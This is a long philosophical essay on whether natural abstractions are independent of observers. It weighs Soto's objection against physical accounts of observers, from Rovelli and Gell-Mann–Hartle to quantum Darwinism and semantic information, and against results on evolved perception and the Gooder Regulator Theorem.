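In *Reflections on the asymmetry of causation* (2023), the philosopher Jenann Ismael says that complete freedom to choose a coarse-graining lets one trivially reverse the arrow of time. If all the microstates in an ordinary macrostate evolve for a century and every molecule's motion is then reversed, the resulting microstates will all return to a reversed copy of the original macrostate a century later. They form a region of the same size as that macrostate, and although the region is wildly tangled, the mathematics allows anyone to call it a macrostate.

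Ismael thinks this is the wrong test, because it treats the observer as viewing the world from outside. She asks instead which agents with sensors, the means to act, and the ability to learn from the results could physically exist. She cites a model by Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel in which such an agent must give off heat as it works, so its sense of past and future lines up with the thermodynamic gradient around it. On her account, agents exist because the gradient leaves records, such as footprints, that a creature can exploit. She compares agents to turbines, which turn with the current because people build them to exploit it.

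Ismael's argument gives the defenders a much better class of observers than the small balls, which have no memory and do nothing. But it assumes a world that already has a thermodynamic gradient in the ordinary variables. In an endnote, she calls the conjecture a more radical challenge than the one she has answered. She leaves open whether physical constraints rule out a real subsystem with a reversed gradient.

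Rovelli has since become more cautious. The 2018 paper on past low entropy traces that low entropy to a single variable, the scale factor, which measures how far the universe has expanded and was far from its equilibrium value early on. Some variable is always far from equilibrium in any large system, so the paper must explain why this one counts as macroscopic. Rovelli leaves two answers open. The scale factor may be objectively special, perhaps because it interacts directly with everything else, or it may be special only because of how we couple to the universe. If the first answer is right, any observer would find it hard to avoid the scale factor, which would help the case for natural abstractions.

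In *The layers that build up the notion of time* (2021), Rovelli calls the observer-dependent arrow of time "a speculative but intriguing possibility", and still insists that the available interactions determine the choice of macroscopic variables. In *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* (2024), he calls the idea "highly speculative" and says that he sees counter-arguments and isn't sure it is correct, but is a bit in love with it.

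The 2024 text also lists four ways to define macroscopic variables: as those that humans can measure and control, as any variables one likes, as those with special dynamics, or as those through which one system couples to another. Rovelli includes under special dynamics the variables whose behaviour is predictable with little knowledge of anything else. This criterion is close to the test of closed partitions and mentions no observer, but it doesn't exclude any of the small balls. If each of the twenty large balls changes sides independently and at the same rate, then for every subset, the number of its members on the right determines the probabilities of the next number. All the subset counts are therefore closed, and the noise acts on one ball at a time. To exclude the small balls, a defender has to argue, as Albert did, that the couplings do not exist.

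## Whether an observer can be identified without a prior coarse-graining

We can't say which couplings exist until we have said which things are coupled. Rovelli's small balls are single particles, so it is easy to point to one. A bacterium or a person is harder to pick out, because molecules pass in and out of a living body and only their arrangement persists. Picking out a person means grouping together all the microstates that contain that person, and this grouping is already a partition. The reply to Soto derives partitions from observers, so if we need a partition to find the observers, the reply is partly circular.

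### Soto's self-preserving patterns

On Soto's account, a person is a pattern that stays within the class "alive" and easily tracks the partitions that share information with it. The same would hold for a self-preserving pattern in any other partition, so a universe that looks like noise to us might contain creatures that track their own equivalents of pressure.

Soto accepts homomorphic encryption as an example. It lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so a computer could in principle run an encrypted simulation of a creature and its surroundings. Anyone without the key would see apparently random digits in memory, though the creature's world was orderly in its own terms. The example shows that a pattern can be real and have effects even if outsiders can't read it. But the simulation would run on chips with ordinary voltages, and an outsider could see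 that the machine was working. Soto's conjecture requires creatures whose physical basis is as hard to recognise as their thoughts.

One reader asked Soto for a model universe with two such pattern-worlds in the same matter, other than a trivial one made of two unconnected halves. Soto answered that some triviality is unavoidable, because two worlds that share no information are independent by definition. This is fair, and the two noisy bits are a small example of two such worlds, since *a* and the parity share no information at any one moment, yet each predicts its own future. But neither resembles a creature, and Soto offers no model in which both patterns contain an observer.

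He compares his idea to dust theory, from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. In the novel, a simulated man notices no interruption when computers calculate his successive states out of order and in scattered places. The man concludes that the computers are unnecessary, because someone reading events the right way would find the same states in dust scattered across the universe.

Putnam's argument about computation leads to a similar result. A rock passes through a long series of different microstates, so if we label them in order with the successive states of any program, we can read the rock as running that program. If this labelling is enough to make the rock a computer, and if running a certain program is enough to be an observer, then every rock contains every observer. There would then be no definite answer to what observers can distinguish.

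### Replies to Putnam and to dust theory

A computation is a causal process in which earlier states bring about later ones. Nothing travels faster than light, so events too far apart for light to connect them can't be steps in one computation. This rules out much of the dust, but it rules out little in rocks and gases. Light crosses a one-metre box in about 3.3 nanoseconds, so over longer intervals any part of a gas in the box can affect any other part, and the gas's earlier states do bring about its later ones.

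Critics of Putnam usually add that a reading must also hold for what would have happened in other circumstances. A calculator that shows 4 for 2 + 2 would have shown 5 for 2 + 3, whereas Putnam labels only the microstates that the rock actually passes through. This sounds decisive, but labels that change with time can get round it. Let T be the law that takes each microstate to the next one, and suppose that it is reversible, as in classical mechanics. Let C be one step of the program, and let f assign a starting state of the program to every microstate in any way at all. At time t, label the microstate s with

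Lₜ(s) = Cᵗ(f(T⁻ᵗ(s))).

This means running the physics back to the start, looking up the label there, and running the program forward t steps. It follows that

Lₜ₊₁(T(s)) = C(Lₜ(s))

for every microstate s, including all those that the rock never enters. The reading therefore survives any change to the rock's starting state, for any program that takes no input. Whoever works out the labels does all the computing.

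Critics can exclude this reading only by adding requirements. They might require each part of the program's state to correspond to a separate part of the object, as each bit in a computer's memory has its own location, and require inputs from outside to produce the right effects. The rock fails both tests. But "a separate part" here means a part in a separate place, so the stronger requirement assumes a division of the world into places.

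Another reply is that badly matched categories lead to more errors. Suppose a creature counts light from 600 to 800 nanometres as red and light from 400 to 600 as not red, and its eye can be wrong by up to 10 nanometres either way. If all errors in that range are equally likely and the light is spread evenly across the spectrum, the creature misclassifies only 1.25 per cent of it. If the spectrum is instead divided into 400 bands one nanometre wide, and a coin toss decides whether each band counts as red, even the creature's best guesses will be wrong about 41 per cent of the time.

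To do much better, it would have to locate the wavelength to the nearest nanometre, which takes 8.6 bits instead of one. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is now the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. This is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, so the minimum heat from erasing the extra bits is only about 6 per cent of the energy in one photon of green light.

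An observer would need far more energy to use a shuffled partition of a gas. To sort a cubic centimetre of argon into shuffled classes, it generally needs the full microstate, about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits. Erasing that record would release about 1.9 joules, roughly twelve times the thermal energy of the gas. Repeating this every nanosecond would take nearly two gigawatts, unless the observer could undo each measurement exactly.

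Soto could answer that the resources a creature needs to detect a category depend on how the creature is built, and for mildly fragmented categories he would be right. Chlorophyll absorbs blue and red light strongly but absorbs little of the green light in between, so a plant needs nothing extra to treat two distant parts of the spectrum alike. However, a molecule needs a separate transition for each band, and 200 scattered bands would need a great many. The argument from resources therefore works against badly fragmented categories, at least for bodies made of ordinary molecules, but it doesn't single out the categories that people use.

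The size of the translation table can also be an obstacle, but only when the table must cover states that never occur and no shorter rule generates its entries. A table that interprets a rock as carrying out one run of a program needs only one entry for each step, so a table for a billion-step run would fit on a phone. A table covering every possible state of a system with 300 binary parts needs 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, entries, some twenty billion times the number of atoms in the observable universe.

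Soto is not convinced that the size of the mapping matters. Functionalism is the view that a mind is whatever plays the right functional role, and he says that a version limited to mappings below some complexity C would need a reason for that value of C. He is right that no such cutoff could show that a hidden creature doesn't exist. The creature can function without anything storing the mapping, which only outsiders need. But the defenders are interested in observers whose concepts we could learn, and anyone who learned them would have to store the mapping in a finite memory. For that purpose the limit is a physical quantity, though its value varies with the observer.

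More than one reading can pass all these tests, because Hemmo and Shenker's point that choosing labels means choosing a partition applies to working computers too. Take a gate with two inputs and one output, each at a low, medium or high voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If only "high" counts as 1, the gate computes AND. If "medium" also counts as 1, it computes OR. Both readings hold for all possible inputs and are about equally easy to use. The ambiguity is mild, though, because both readings come from merging classes of the same three-way partition. Someone who could identify the three voltage levels would already know most of what matters about the gate.

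### Gell-Mann and Hartle's information-gathering systems

The best-developed physical account of why observers use familiar variables comes from Gell-Mann and Hartle. They treat the universe as a closed quantum system that contains every observer and every instrument. In their framework, a history is a sequence of alternatives at successive times, such as a planet being in one region on Monday and another on Tuesday. An operator C_α represents each history α, and ρ represents the initial condition of the universe. The interference between two histories is

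D(α′, α) = Tr(C_α′ ρ C_α†).

When this is close to zero for every pair of different histories, the set of histories decoheres, and D(α, α) is then the probability of history α. A decohering set is called a realm. In the familiar quasiclassical realm, the alternatives are ranges of values for quantities such as energy density, averaged over small regions of space, and these values follow nearly deterministic laws.

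Gell-Mann and Hartle's *Equivalent Sets of Histories and Multiple Quasiclassical Realms* describes an observer as an information gathering and utilizing system, or IGUS. An IGUS finds regularities in the data it receives, compresses them into a rough model, and uses the model to predict and act. The results put selection pressure on competing models. People, bacteria and suitably programmed computers are examples.

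Quantum mechanics gives the quasiclassical realm no special status, so Gell-Mann and Hartle look to evolution to explain why an IGUS uses it. *Quantum Mechanics in the Light of Quantum Cosmology* (2018), an online edition of their 1990 paper, says that an IGUS "evolves to exploit" a predictable realm. Hartle adds in his lectures *The Quantum Mechanics of Cosmology* (2018) that quasiclassical regularities are simple enough for rudimentary, easily evolved algorithms to predict. Some birds, for example, navigate by the stars, using eyes that can distinguish one position of a star from another but did not evolve to distinguish one quantum superposition of star positions from another.

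This account supports the defenders' claim that observers don't choose their variables. It also lets us look for observers inside a realm without a prior category of living things. But someone has to pick the realm first, and *The Nine Lives of Schroedinger's Cat* raises this problem when it asks which quasiclassical realm we should use to study the evolution of an IGUS. Hartle doesn't claim to describe observers from outside any realm. In *Quantum Buzzwords* (2020), he writes that people are part of the quasiclassical realm because they are themselves described in its variables. That is consistent, but Soto would say the same about a creature in any other partition.

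Gell-Mann and Hartle accept that other realms might contain observers. In one such realm, based on work by Seth Lloyd, the whole universe is a quantum computer that changes state deterministically at equal ticks of time, and presumably contains IGUSes that are programs. There might also be a second quasiclassical realm with different variables and different approximate laws. Gell-Mann and Hartle see no paradox in different realms having their own observers. They suggest comparing the probability that IGUSes evolve in each realm, though they say nobody can do this calculation in practice.

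They do show that some apparent alternatives are the same realm in disguise. Suppose one fixed transformation U changes the initial condition, the laws and the histories together:

ρ → UρU⁻¹, H → UHU⁻¹, C_α → UC_αU⁻¹,

where H is the Hamiltonian, which encodes the laws of motion. All the probabilities stay the same, and the new description has the same form as the old one in suitably transformed fields, so it describes the same physical situation. This deals with one of Soto's examples, in which someone obfuscates the code of our universe by shuffling positions in space. The shuffled code contains the same observers as before, with the same relation to their surroundings. It doesn't deal with his shuffled partitions, where the laws stay fixed and only the way of grouping microstates changes.

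### Dowker and Kent's objections

The physicists Fay Dowker and Adrian Kent object that nothing in the theory keeps an IGUS in the quasiclassical realm. Suppose a set of histories is quasiclassical up to time t. We can continue it after t with more quasiclassical alternatives or, as *Incompatible Multiple Consistent Sets of Histories and Measures of Quantumness* (2017) explains, with alternatives whose behaviour is far from classical. Both continuations can give well-defined probabilities, although they generally can't be combined. They are identical up to t, including the IGUS's whole evolutionary history, so evolution cannot explain why its world should stay quasiclassical. Dowker and Kent write in *Properties of Consistent Histories* that consistency is a very weak condition, and that most sets that satisfy it have little to do with the world we observe.

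Gell-Mann and Hartle reply that quantum mechanics assigns probabilities to histories within a realm but not to the realms themselves. They recommend using words such as "exist" and "happen" only for alternatives within a single realm. Robert Griffiths, who introduced the consistent histories approach, agrees in *Choice of Consistent Family, and Quantum Incompatibility* that the theory singles out no particular set of histories. But he denies that choosing one means choosing among mutually exclusive alternatives. These answers may protect the theory from contradiction, but they don't supply the principle favouring quasiclassical sets that Dowker and Kent wanted and that a defender of natural abstractions also needs.

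Dowker and Kent also question the definition of an IGUS in *On the Consistent Histories Approach to Quantum Mechanics*. They point out that an IGUS must be a coarse-graining within some set of histories, and that no known principle determines where the organism ends. It might be everything inside the skin, the brain alone, or the body with a little of its surroundings. Even with the boundary fixed, one could describe a person by energy densities on a fine grid or on the same grid shifted by half a spacing, and neither description refines the other.

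Moving the grid hardly changes predictions about the person. Hu (2012), in *Emergence*, lists robustness under different coarse-grainings among the features of emergent structures, and a person is very robust in this sense. A more serious possibility is that two sets describe the same IGUS identically for half its life and then diverge until they have nothing in common. Dowker and Kent find nothing in the formalism that excludes this or determines which set the IGUS should use to predict its own future.

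### Records in the environment

In the physicist Wojciech Zurek's account, some states of a quantum system, called pointer states, survive interaction with the system's surroundings and leave many copies of themselves in the environment. In *Relative States and the Environment* (2007), he gives the example of a printed page, which scatters light carrying many copies of the text. Readers intercept some of this light and never interact with the ink itself. Zurek calls the spread of these copies quantum Darwinism.

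*Decoherence, quantum Darwinism, and the generic emergence of our objective classical reality* (2018) illustrates this with a deliberately simple model. In one version of it, a system starts in an equal superposition of 0 and 1, and N fragments of the environment all start at 0. The interaction then copies the system's value into every fragment:

(|0⟩ + |1⟩)|00…0⟩/√2 → (|0⟩|00…0⟩ + |1⟩|11…1⟩)/√2.

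An observer who checks any one fragment learns whether the system is 0 or 1, and observers with different fragments agree. The quantum mutual information between the system and a group of fragments is exactly one bit for any group of 1 to N − 1 fragments. It rises to two bits only when the group contains all N. In practice nobody holds all N fragments, so nobody can obtain evidence of the original superposition.

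Horodecki, Korbicz and Horodecki (2013), in *Quantum Origins Of Objectivity*, work out what joint state makes this kind of agreement possible. They call a system's state objective if many observers can discover it independently, without disturbing it. Assuming full decoherence, and no correlations between fragments except those that come from the system, they prove that this requires a state of the form

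ρ = Σᵢ pᵢ |i⟩⟨i| ⊗ ρᵢ^(E₁) ⊗ … ⊗ ρᵢ^(Eₙ),

where each fragment's states for different values of i are perfectly distinguishable. The fragments are independent of one another given i, and every fragment on its own reveals i. These are the mediation and redundancy conditions for a natural latent, so physicists studying quantum measurement and Wentworth and Lorell have arrived at much the same structure. This is good evidence that the structure matters, but both definitions begin with a list of parts.

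Ruth Kastner, a philosopher of physics, calls quantum Darwinism "fatally circular" for this reason in *Comment on "Quantum Darwinism, Decoherence, and the Randomness of Quantum Jumps"* (2014). She argues that the pointer states don't follow without a prior division into a system and its randomly phased surroundings. *Classical system boundaries cannot be determined within quantum Darwinism* (2010) applies a similar argument to agreement between observers. Two people who read different fragments can't show that they are observing the same system unless they first agree on its boundary. Horodecki and colleagues also require their observers to know the pointer states in advance, because the observers otherwise wouldn't know what their information was about.

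Kastner's *'Einselection' of Pointer Observables* (2014) quotes Maximilian Schlosshauer's answer that the interaction between system and environment selects the pointer states on physical grounds, without any observer. Kastner replies that this doesn't reach the real source of the circularity. Schlosshauer is right that the laws determine which states survive once there is a system and an environment. But Kastner also has a point, because the interaction between them is defined only after someone has said what the system and the environment are.

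Zurek gives a partial answer in *Quantum Theory of the Classical* (2022). John Bell had complained of a "shifty split" between the quantum world and the observer, which physicists could put wherever they liked. Zurek treats this freedom as an advantage, because the available information about the system stays the same as the split moves along the chain of records. In the simple model, that information is the same whether the observer's side includes one fragment or a thousand.

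However, this covers only the boundary on the observer's side. Suppose we describe each fragment by whether it agrees with the system, instead of by its own value. After the copying, every fragment is described as "agrees" whatever the system's value is, so none of them carries any information about it. The physical state is the same, but the description no longer contains the records. The problem is that each new variable depends on two things in different places, the fragment and the system. Zeh (2012), in *The role of the observer in the Everett interpretation*, likewise notes that a basis calculated from the quantum state alone depends strongly on exactly where the observer ends. His explanation of why superpositions are inaccessible relies on observers and interactions being local.

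### Scrambling what a system knows about its surroundings

A criterion that started from the physics and picked out observers would avoid some of these problems. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a measure that could serve as such a criterion. They define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that it needs to keep existing. To measure it, they scramble the correlations between the system and its environment and check whether the system is less able to keep existing.

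If we swap rocks between fields, a year later they will be as intact as they would have been anyway, so a rock gains almost nothing from its correlations with its surroundings. A hurricane moved to a different patch of warm ocean under cool air will also be much the same an hour later. But a bird that has hidden food in one forest is more likely to starve if we move it to another, because its memory of where it hid the food no longer helps.

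Viability is the measure of how well a system is surviving. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define it as minus the entropy of the system's states, since an organism can stay alive only in a tiny fraction of the arrangements its atoms could take. They cite an estimate for *E. coli* of about one in 2⁴⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The value of the system's initial information is then

ΔV = S(after scrambling) − S(actual),

where S is the system's entropy at a later time τ. They also look for the scrambling that destroys as much information as possible without changing the system's viability. Whatever information survives is the semantic information.

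Their worked example has five locations in a row, with food placed at random in one of them. The agent starts in the middle and can eat once it is within one step of the food. It knows exactly where the food is, which amounts to log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. But food in any of the three middle locations is within reach from the start, so the agent only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between, which takes 1.37 bits. This partition of the environment into three classes comes from how the agent survives, and nobody has to choose it directly.

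This comes close to what the defenders need, and the entropy measure avoids Soto's problem of having to specify the class "alive" beforehand. A good deal still has to be supplied:

- a division of the world into system and environment
- the time τ at which to check on the system
- a probability distribution over the initial states
- a measure of viability
- a measure of correlation and a way to scramble it.

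The states themselves may already be macrostates. In the food example, Kolchinsky and Wolpert include a high-entropy macrostate for death. They also acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function, though they hope someone could eventually derive it from the dynamics.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest identifying agents automatically by trying different decompositions, timescales and initial distributions, and keeping those for which semantic information is largest. They leave this to future work.

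The result of such a search depends on which divisions it includes. Suppose there are sixteen microstates, given by four binary digits, and we want to divide them into a system with four states and an environment with four states. If the system has to consist of two of the digits, there are six possible divisions. If we can arrange the microstates in a four-by-four grid in any way, there are 36,324,288,000.

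A search over all the grids would produce spurious agents. Suppose a source is 0 or 1 at random, and a detector starts at 0 and then copies the source. If the system is the detector, it has no initial correlation with the source to scramble, so it has no stored semantic information. Now suppose the system is d, which is 1 if the detector and source differ and 0 if they match. At the start d equals the source's value, so the two share one bit. After the copying, d is always 0, so its entropy is zero. If we first scramble the correlation between d and the source, d ends up random, with an entropy of one bit. By this measure, d uses a bit of information to maintain itself, and a search would find something like d wherever one thing records another.

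Nobody would call d an organism, and the obvious objection to it is that it isn't in one place. A search restricted to compact regions of matter would exclude it. We could then use Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure to compare the remaining candidates, which is a real advance on recognising observers by eye.

### Where the regress ends

Identifying an observer doesn't always require another observer first, so the regress isn't vicious. We can start with a rough description of the world, look for things in it that gather and use information, and work out what those things can distinguish. We can then describe the world again in those terms and check whether the same things turn up. Our own description is a fixed point of this procedure, because biologists describe human bodies using positions, temperatures and concentrations, all of which those bodies can measure.

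Consistency alone does not make the description unique. The encrypted creature would pass the same test in its own variables, and so would an IGUS in a goblin world. Gell-Mann and Hartle's evolutionary account, like Rovelli's anthropic one, explains why observers fit the regularities around them, but it doesn't imply that only one set of regularities could have observers.

Locality excludes many of the alternatives. The time-dependent labels for the rock depend on the exact state of the whole rock, the altered fragments depend on the distant system, and d depends on two objects at once. If we assume that things have places and interact mainly with their neighbours, we can look for compact regions that use what crosses their boundaries to keep themselves going, without knowing about pressure or life in advance. The edge of each region will be vague, and Dowker and Kent are right that no principle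 makes it sharp. But vagueness about where a person's skin ends is a much smaller problem than being unable to tell a person from a shuffled partition of a gas.

The regress therefore ends in a fact about locality. Whether this counts as a coarse-graining depends on where the division into places comes from. If the laws of physics single out one division in which interactions are short-range, as independent noise singled out the original bits in the two-bit system, no observer has to supply it. Ordinary physics suggests that they do, because influences take time to travel and most forces between neutral bodies fade quickly with distance. If places turn out to depend on the observer's coupling, as Rovelli suspects they might in quantum gravity, the regress no longer ends there. Either way, locality is an extra premise about our universe that does not follow from observers being physical.

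## Whether goals and queries are also fixed by physics

The reply to Soto must cover goals as well as senses, because what an observer with limited memory can discard from its observable set S depends on what it wants to know or bring about. The reply's fourth premise, that physics also shapes the queries observers pose, therefore needs its own support.

### Goals an organism can act on

Soto argues in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (2024) that evolution should give creatures only goals that they can pursue using S. In the toy gas of four molecules, suppose a goal is a set of microstates that a creature tries to bring about. Leaving out the empty set and the set of all sixteen microstates, there are 2¹⁶ − 2 = 65,534 possible goals. A creature that sees only a gauge showing the left-count can tell whether it has succeeded for 2⁵ − 2 = 30 of them, the ones that include either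 all or none of the microstates that give each reading. The argument therefore rules out more than 99.9 per cent of the goals, but it gives no reason to prefer any of the remaining 30.

The laws of physics don't fix an observer's goals or queries, since species with very different goals live under the same laws. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an online post that criticises the hypothesis, points out that mice presumably have a concept for the vibrations of a cat creeping up behind them, which humans lack because they don't need it. A defender could answer that the full physical history of mice explains why they fear cats. That is true, but it means that mice don't choose their goals, just as an antenna observer doesn't choose the beam it sits in, and every species can still have different goals.

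The argument also has exceptions. People care about things they will never observe, such as how their grandchildren fare after they themselves have died. An engineer can give a machine an objective that its sensors can't detect. The machine would pursue it badly, but no physical law prevents anyone from building such a machine.

An animal's senses evolved partly to serve its goals, so the fit between the two is not independent evidence that either reflects the structure of the world. The philosopher W. V. Quine addressed a similar circularity in his 1969 essay "Natural Kinds". People learn from experience by expecting similar things to behave alike, which works only if the things that seem similar to them really do behave alike. Quine explained this match by natural selection, since creatures whose sense of similarity misled them tended to die before reproducing. He acknowledged that this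 explanation is circular, because Darwin's theory itself rests on learning from experience. But he didn't think the circularity was a fault, because he regarded philosophy as part of science, with no standpoint outside science from which to justify it.

Quine's explanation is a reasonable answer to somebody who doubts that learning from experience works at all. Soto accepts that our groupings work for us, but asks whether other groupings could work as well for other creatures. Quine's explanation leaves that open, because it relies on births and deaths, which are already macrostates. Quine did add that science revises our inborn standards. Colour, for example, dominates our sense of similarity but matters little in basic physics. This point helps the defenders, but it applies only to creatures that do science.

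### Fitness and accuracy

Natural selection might even favour perceptions that are useful because they are inaccurate. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman compares perception to a computer desktop, whose icons help people use the machine without resembling anything inside it. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates his view with a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. The frog gains nothing by distinguishing water that is too salty from water that is too fresh, so on Hoffman's view both should look the same to it. The frog would divide water according to its own needs, ignoring the order of the salt concentrations.

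*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, by Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues, states a theorem to this effect for two strategies that receive the same percepts. A "truth" organism works out which state of the world most probably caused each percept, then picks the percept whose most probable state has the highest fitness value. A "fitness-only" organism picks the percept with the highest average fitness over all the states that could have caused it.

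In their example, three foods are worth 20, 4 and 3 points and occur with probabilities 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7. Each produces one of two percepts. The first percept most probably comes from the 4-point food and the second from the 3-point food, so the truth organism chooses the first and earns 5 points on average. But the second has a one-in-five chance of coming from the 20-point food, and its average is 6.6. The theorem generalises this result. With n possible percepts, the probability that fitness-only strictly dominates truth, over all possible fitness functions and prior probabilities, is at least

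(n − 3)/(n − 1).

This is 1/3 for four percepts and 0.98 for 101.

The result is weaker than its title suggests. Both organisms have the same senses, so the theorem compares two ways of using a percept and doesn't show which partitions the senses will come to make. The fitness-only organism also uses more information about the world, because it needs the probability of every state, while the truth organism discards everything except the likeliest state. If each percept came from only one state, the two organisms would always make the same choice. The proof also treats fitness and prior probability as almost arbitrary, unrelated functions, and counts the percepts that each strategy ranks highest as if they were paired at random.

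Computer simulations support Hoffman's view more directly, because the perceptual map itself evolves in them. The main criticism, from Berke and colleagues, is that these simulations gave each organism only one task. If the same frog also ate larvae that live in fresh water, it would need the distinction that is useless for laying its eggs.

Berke and colleagues ran the simulations again with many tasks. Their world has eleven resources in a fixed order, and each agent has a mapping that makes it see every resource as red or green. A mapping counts as accurate if all the reds fall on one side of the order and all the greens on the other. Only about one per cent of the 2,048 possible mappings are accurate. A task is a function that gives each resource a payoff. Agents know which task they face and can adapt their choices to it, but they can't change which colour they see each resource as.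 Populations of 1,000 agents then evolved for 1,500 generations. An accurate mapping came to dominate in 8 per cent of the simulations with one task, 12 per cent with five, and 97 per cent with 2,000. Two tasks were enough for accurate mappings to dominate if the tasks differed sharply.

These results depend on the assumption that goals don't change how things look, which Berke and colleagues describe as deeply controversial. They also depend on the tasks, because every payoff function in the simulations was smooth, meaning that neighbouring resources had similar payoffs. Berke and colleagues accept that with "jumpy" payoffs they would expect no tendency towards accurate mappings. They reply that perceiving a dimension with no connection to fitness would be pointless, which is true. But if we shuffled the eleven resources and made the payoffs smooth in the shuffled order, evolution would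 favour mappings that respect that order instead. There are 462 ways to split eleven resources into five and six, and only two of them keep neighbours together in the original order. Evolution favours those two because the payoffs are smooth in that order, and a large number of tasks would not be enough without that smoothness.

Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, makes this dependence exact. If f(w) is the payoff of state w in task f, the task distance between two states is

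σ²(w, w′) = average over tasks of (f(w) − f(w′))².

An organism that gives two states the same percept incurs a loss proportional to this distance, so it can merge them without loss exactly when no task it ever faces depends on the difference between them. With a single task, the best perceptions can be the kind Hoffman describes. With more varied tasks, the best perceptions keep more distinctions, as far as the organism's capacity allows. Dalla Riva treats the distribution of tasks as an arbitrary input, so two species with different distributions can have different best partitions of the same world.

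### Two agents on one kind of board

*Abstractions are not Natural* isolates the effect of goals with a simple game. The board has 6 × 6 squares, each black or white, and starts in a random pattern. An agent sees the whole board, moves a cursor one square at a time and can flip the colour of the square under it. After a million time steps it receives a score. One agent gets a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. The other gets a point for every white square on the rim and every black square in the central 4 × 4 block.

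A program with unlimited memory could play perfectly by listing what to do on each of the 36 squares. If the programs had to be short, the first agent's would probably test whether the cursor is in the top or bottom half, and the second agent's whether it is on the rim or in the centre. The two agents form different categories even though they have the same senses and limits.

Knowing which half of the board a square is in gives no information about whether it is central, because eight of the eighteen squares in each half lie in the centre. If the first agent could tell only rim from centre, it would score 18 out of 36 whatever rule it followed, the same as the average for a random board.

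In a reply to the post, one defender of the hypothesis granted that a lack of convergence between systems with different goals would count heavily against it, but only if those goals require general-purpose abilities and the systems acquire them. A narrow agent may use only a few of the natural abstractions in its environment. On this view, a system can also use unnatural concepts, but doing so takes far more computation or data.

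The reply is fair, and the formal definitions support it in one respect. The squares start out independent of one another, so the only natural latent over them is a constant, and the agents have no natural abstractions to miss. The game shows that goals alone can produce categories, but it doesn't show that goals would override natural abstractions in a world that had them.

Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, suggested to the post's author that small changes in goals might cause only small changes in abstractions. The game fits this suggestion. If we changed the first agent's target colour on one square, its shortest program would probably keep the two halves and add one exception. The two agents' targets differ on 18 squares, which is as far apart as two targets on this board can be, because reversing every colour leaves an agent's categories unchanged. But two random targets also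 typically differ on 18 squares, give or take three, so Altair's suggestion helps only if real agents' goals cluster.

Another commenter put both agents on the same board. The first agent now has to predict the second, which will keep turning the top part of the rim white, so it needs the rim and the centre as well as the two halves. The commenter argued that if nature includes the players, all four categories are natural. This is a good reply to the claim that agents must share goals to share categories, and it applies the premise that observers are part of the world. But the rim matters to the first agent only because someone put a player that cares about it on the board. A player that cared about the left and right halves would add two more categories. The natural abstractions on the board therefore depend on the players' goals.

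### Learning the goal late

Wentworth's own answer to the problem of goals is that some goals require an agent to track much more than any one specific goal would. In the conversation with Soto, he imagines a game whose players find out only near the end what counts as winning. Until then, they do well to gather information, resources and general-purpose tools, which are likely to be useful whatever the winning condition is. An agent in this position has reason to learn many natural abstractions and to be able to pick up new ones as it goes.

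The formal support comes from the Gooder Regulator Theorem, which Wentworth proved in his 2021 post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. The name refers to a 1970 paper by Conant and Ashby, who argued that whatever controls a system well has to be a model of it. Wentworth objects that their proof would count even a device that copied its input as a model. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* adds that results of the older kind restrict a regulator's behaviour but do not reveal anything about its internal structure.

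In Wentworth's version, let W be the state of the system that matters. The agent first receives data X and stores some of what it learns in a memory M. It then receives further data Y, which determine the game it is playing, and it acts on M and Y together. The payoff depends on X only through W. The theorem has four conditions:

- the agent acts so as to maximise its expected payoff
- the data arrive in two rounds, and the agent must carry information from the first to the second
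- the agent stores as little as it can without lowering that payoff
- whenever two values of X give different probabilities for W, at least one possible game has a different best action for each.

Under these conditions, for any two values x and x′,

M(x) = M(x′) exactly when P(W | x) = P(W | x′).

The proof assumes, as Wentworth does for simplicity, that the best strategy is unique. If x and x′ give the same probabilities for W, every game has the same solution whether the agent sees x or x′, so storing the difference would waste memory. If they give different probabilities, some game requires different actions, so an agent that stored the same thing for both would sometimes play badly. The memory therefore contains everything X reveals about W and nothing else.

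Many successful systems fall outside these conditions. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that artificial life research has produced many systems that perform tasks apparently without a model. A thermostat, for example, takes a new temperature reading each time and doesn't need to remember anything.

For systems that do meet the conditions, the fourth condition matters most, as a variant of the board game shows. In this variant, an agent sees a random board once and learns which question it must answer only after the board disappears.

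| Possible questions | What the agent must remember | Possible memories |
|---|---|---|
| How many squares were black in the top half, or in the bottom half? | The two counts | 19 × 19 = 361 |
| How many squares were black on the rim, or in the centre? | The two counts | 21 × 17 = 357 |
| What colour was any given square? | The whole board | 2³⁶, or about 69 billion |

All three agents learn their goal late, and the theorem applies to each of them. W is the two counts in the first two cases and the whole board in the third. The agents still remember different things. An agent that learns its goal late must prepare for every question in the range, but someone has to specify both the range and W. This again relocates the choice, from a single goal to a set of goals.

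If we avoid choosing between questions by allowing every possible one, the agent has to keep everything that can be learned from X, as in the last row, and no abstraction takes place. For abstraction to occur, something other than the agent's goals must determine what is discarded.

In a gas, chaos can make an agent's particular goal largely irrelevant to what it needs to remember. If W is the state of the gas long after the observation, an agent ready for any question about W needs to remember little more than the conserved quantities and the volume. This is the best case for defenders of natural abstractions, but it still requires W to be the state of the gas after sounds in the box have had time to die away. The theorem also doesn't determine the encoding, such as whether an agent stores a gear's speed and temperature separately or in combination.

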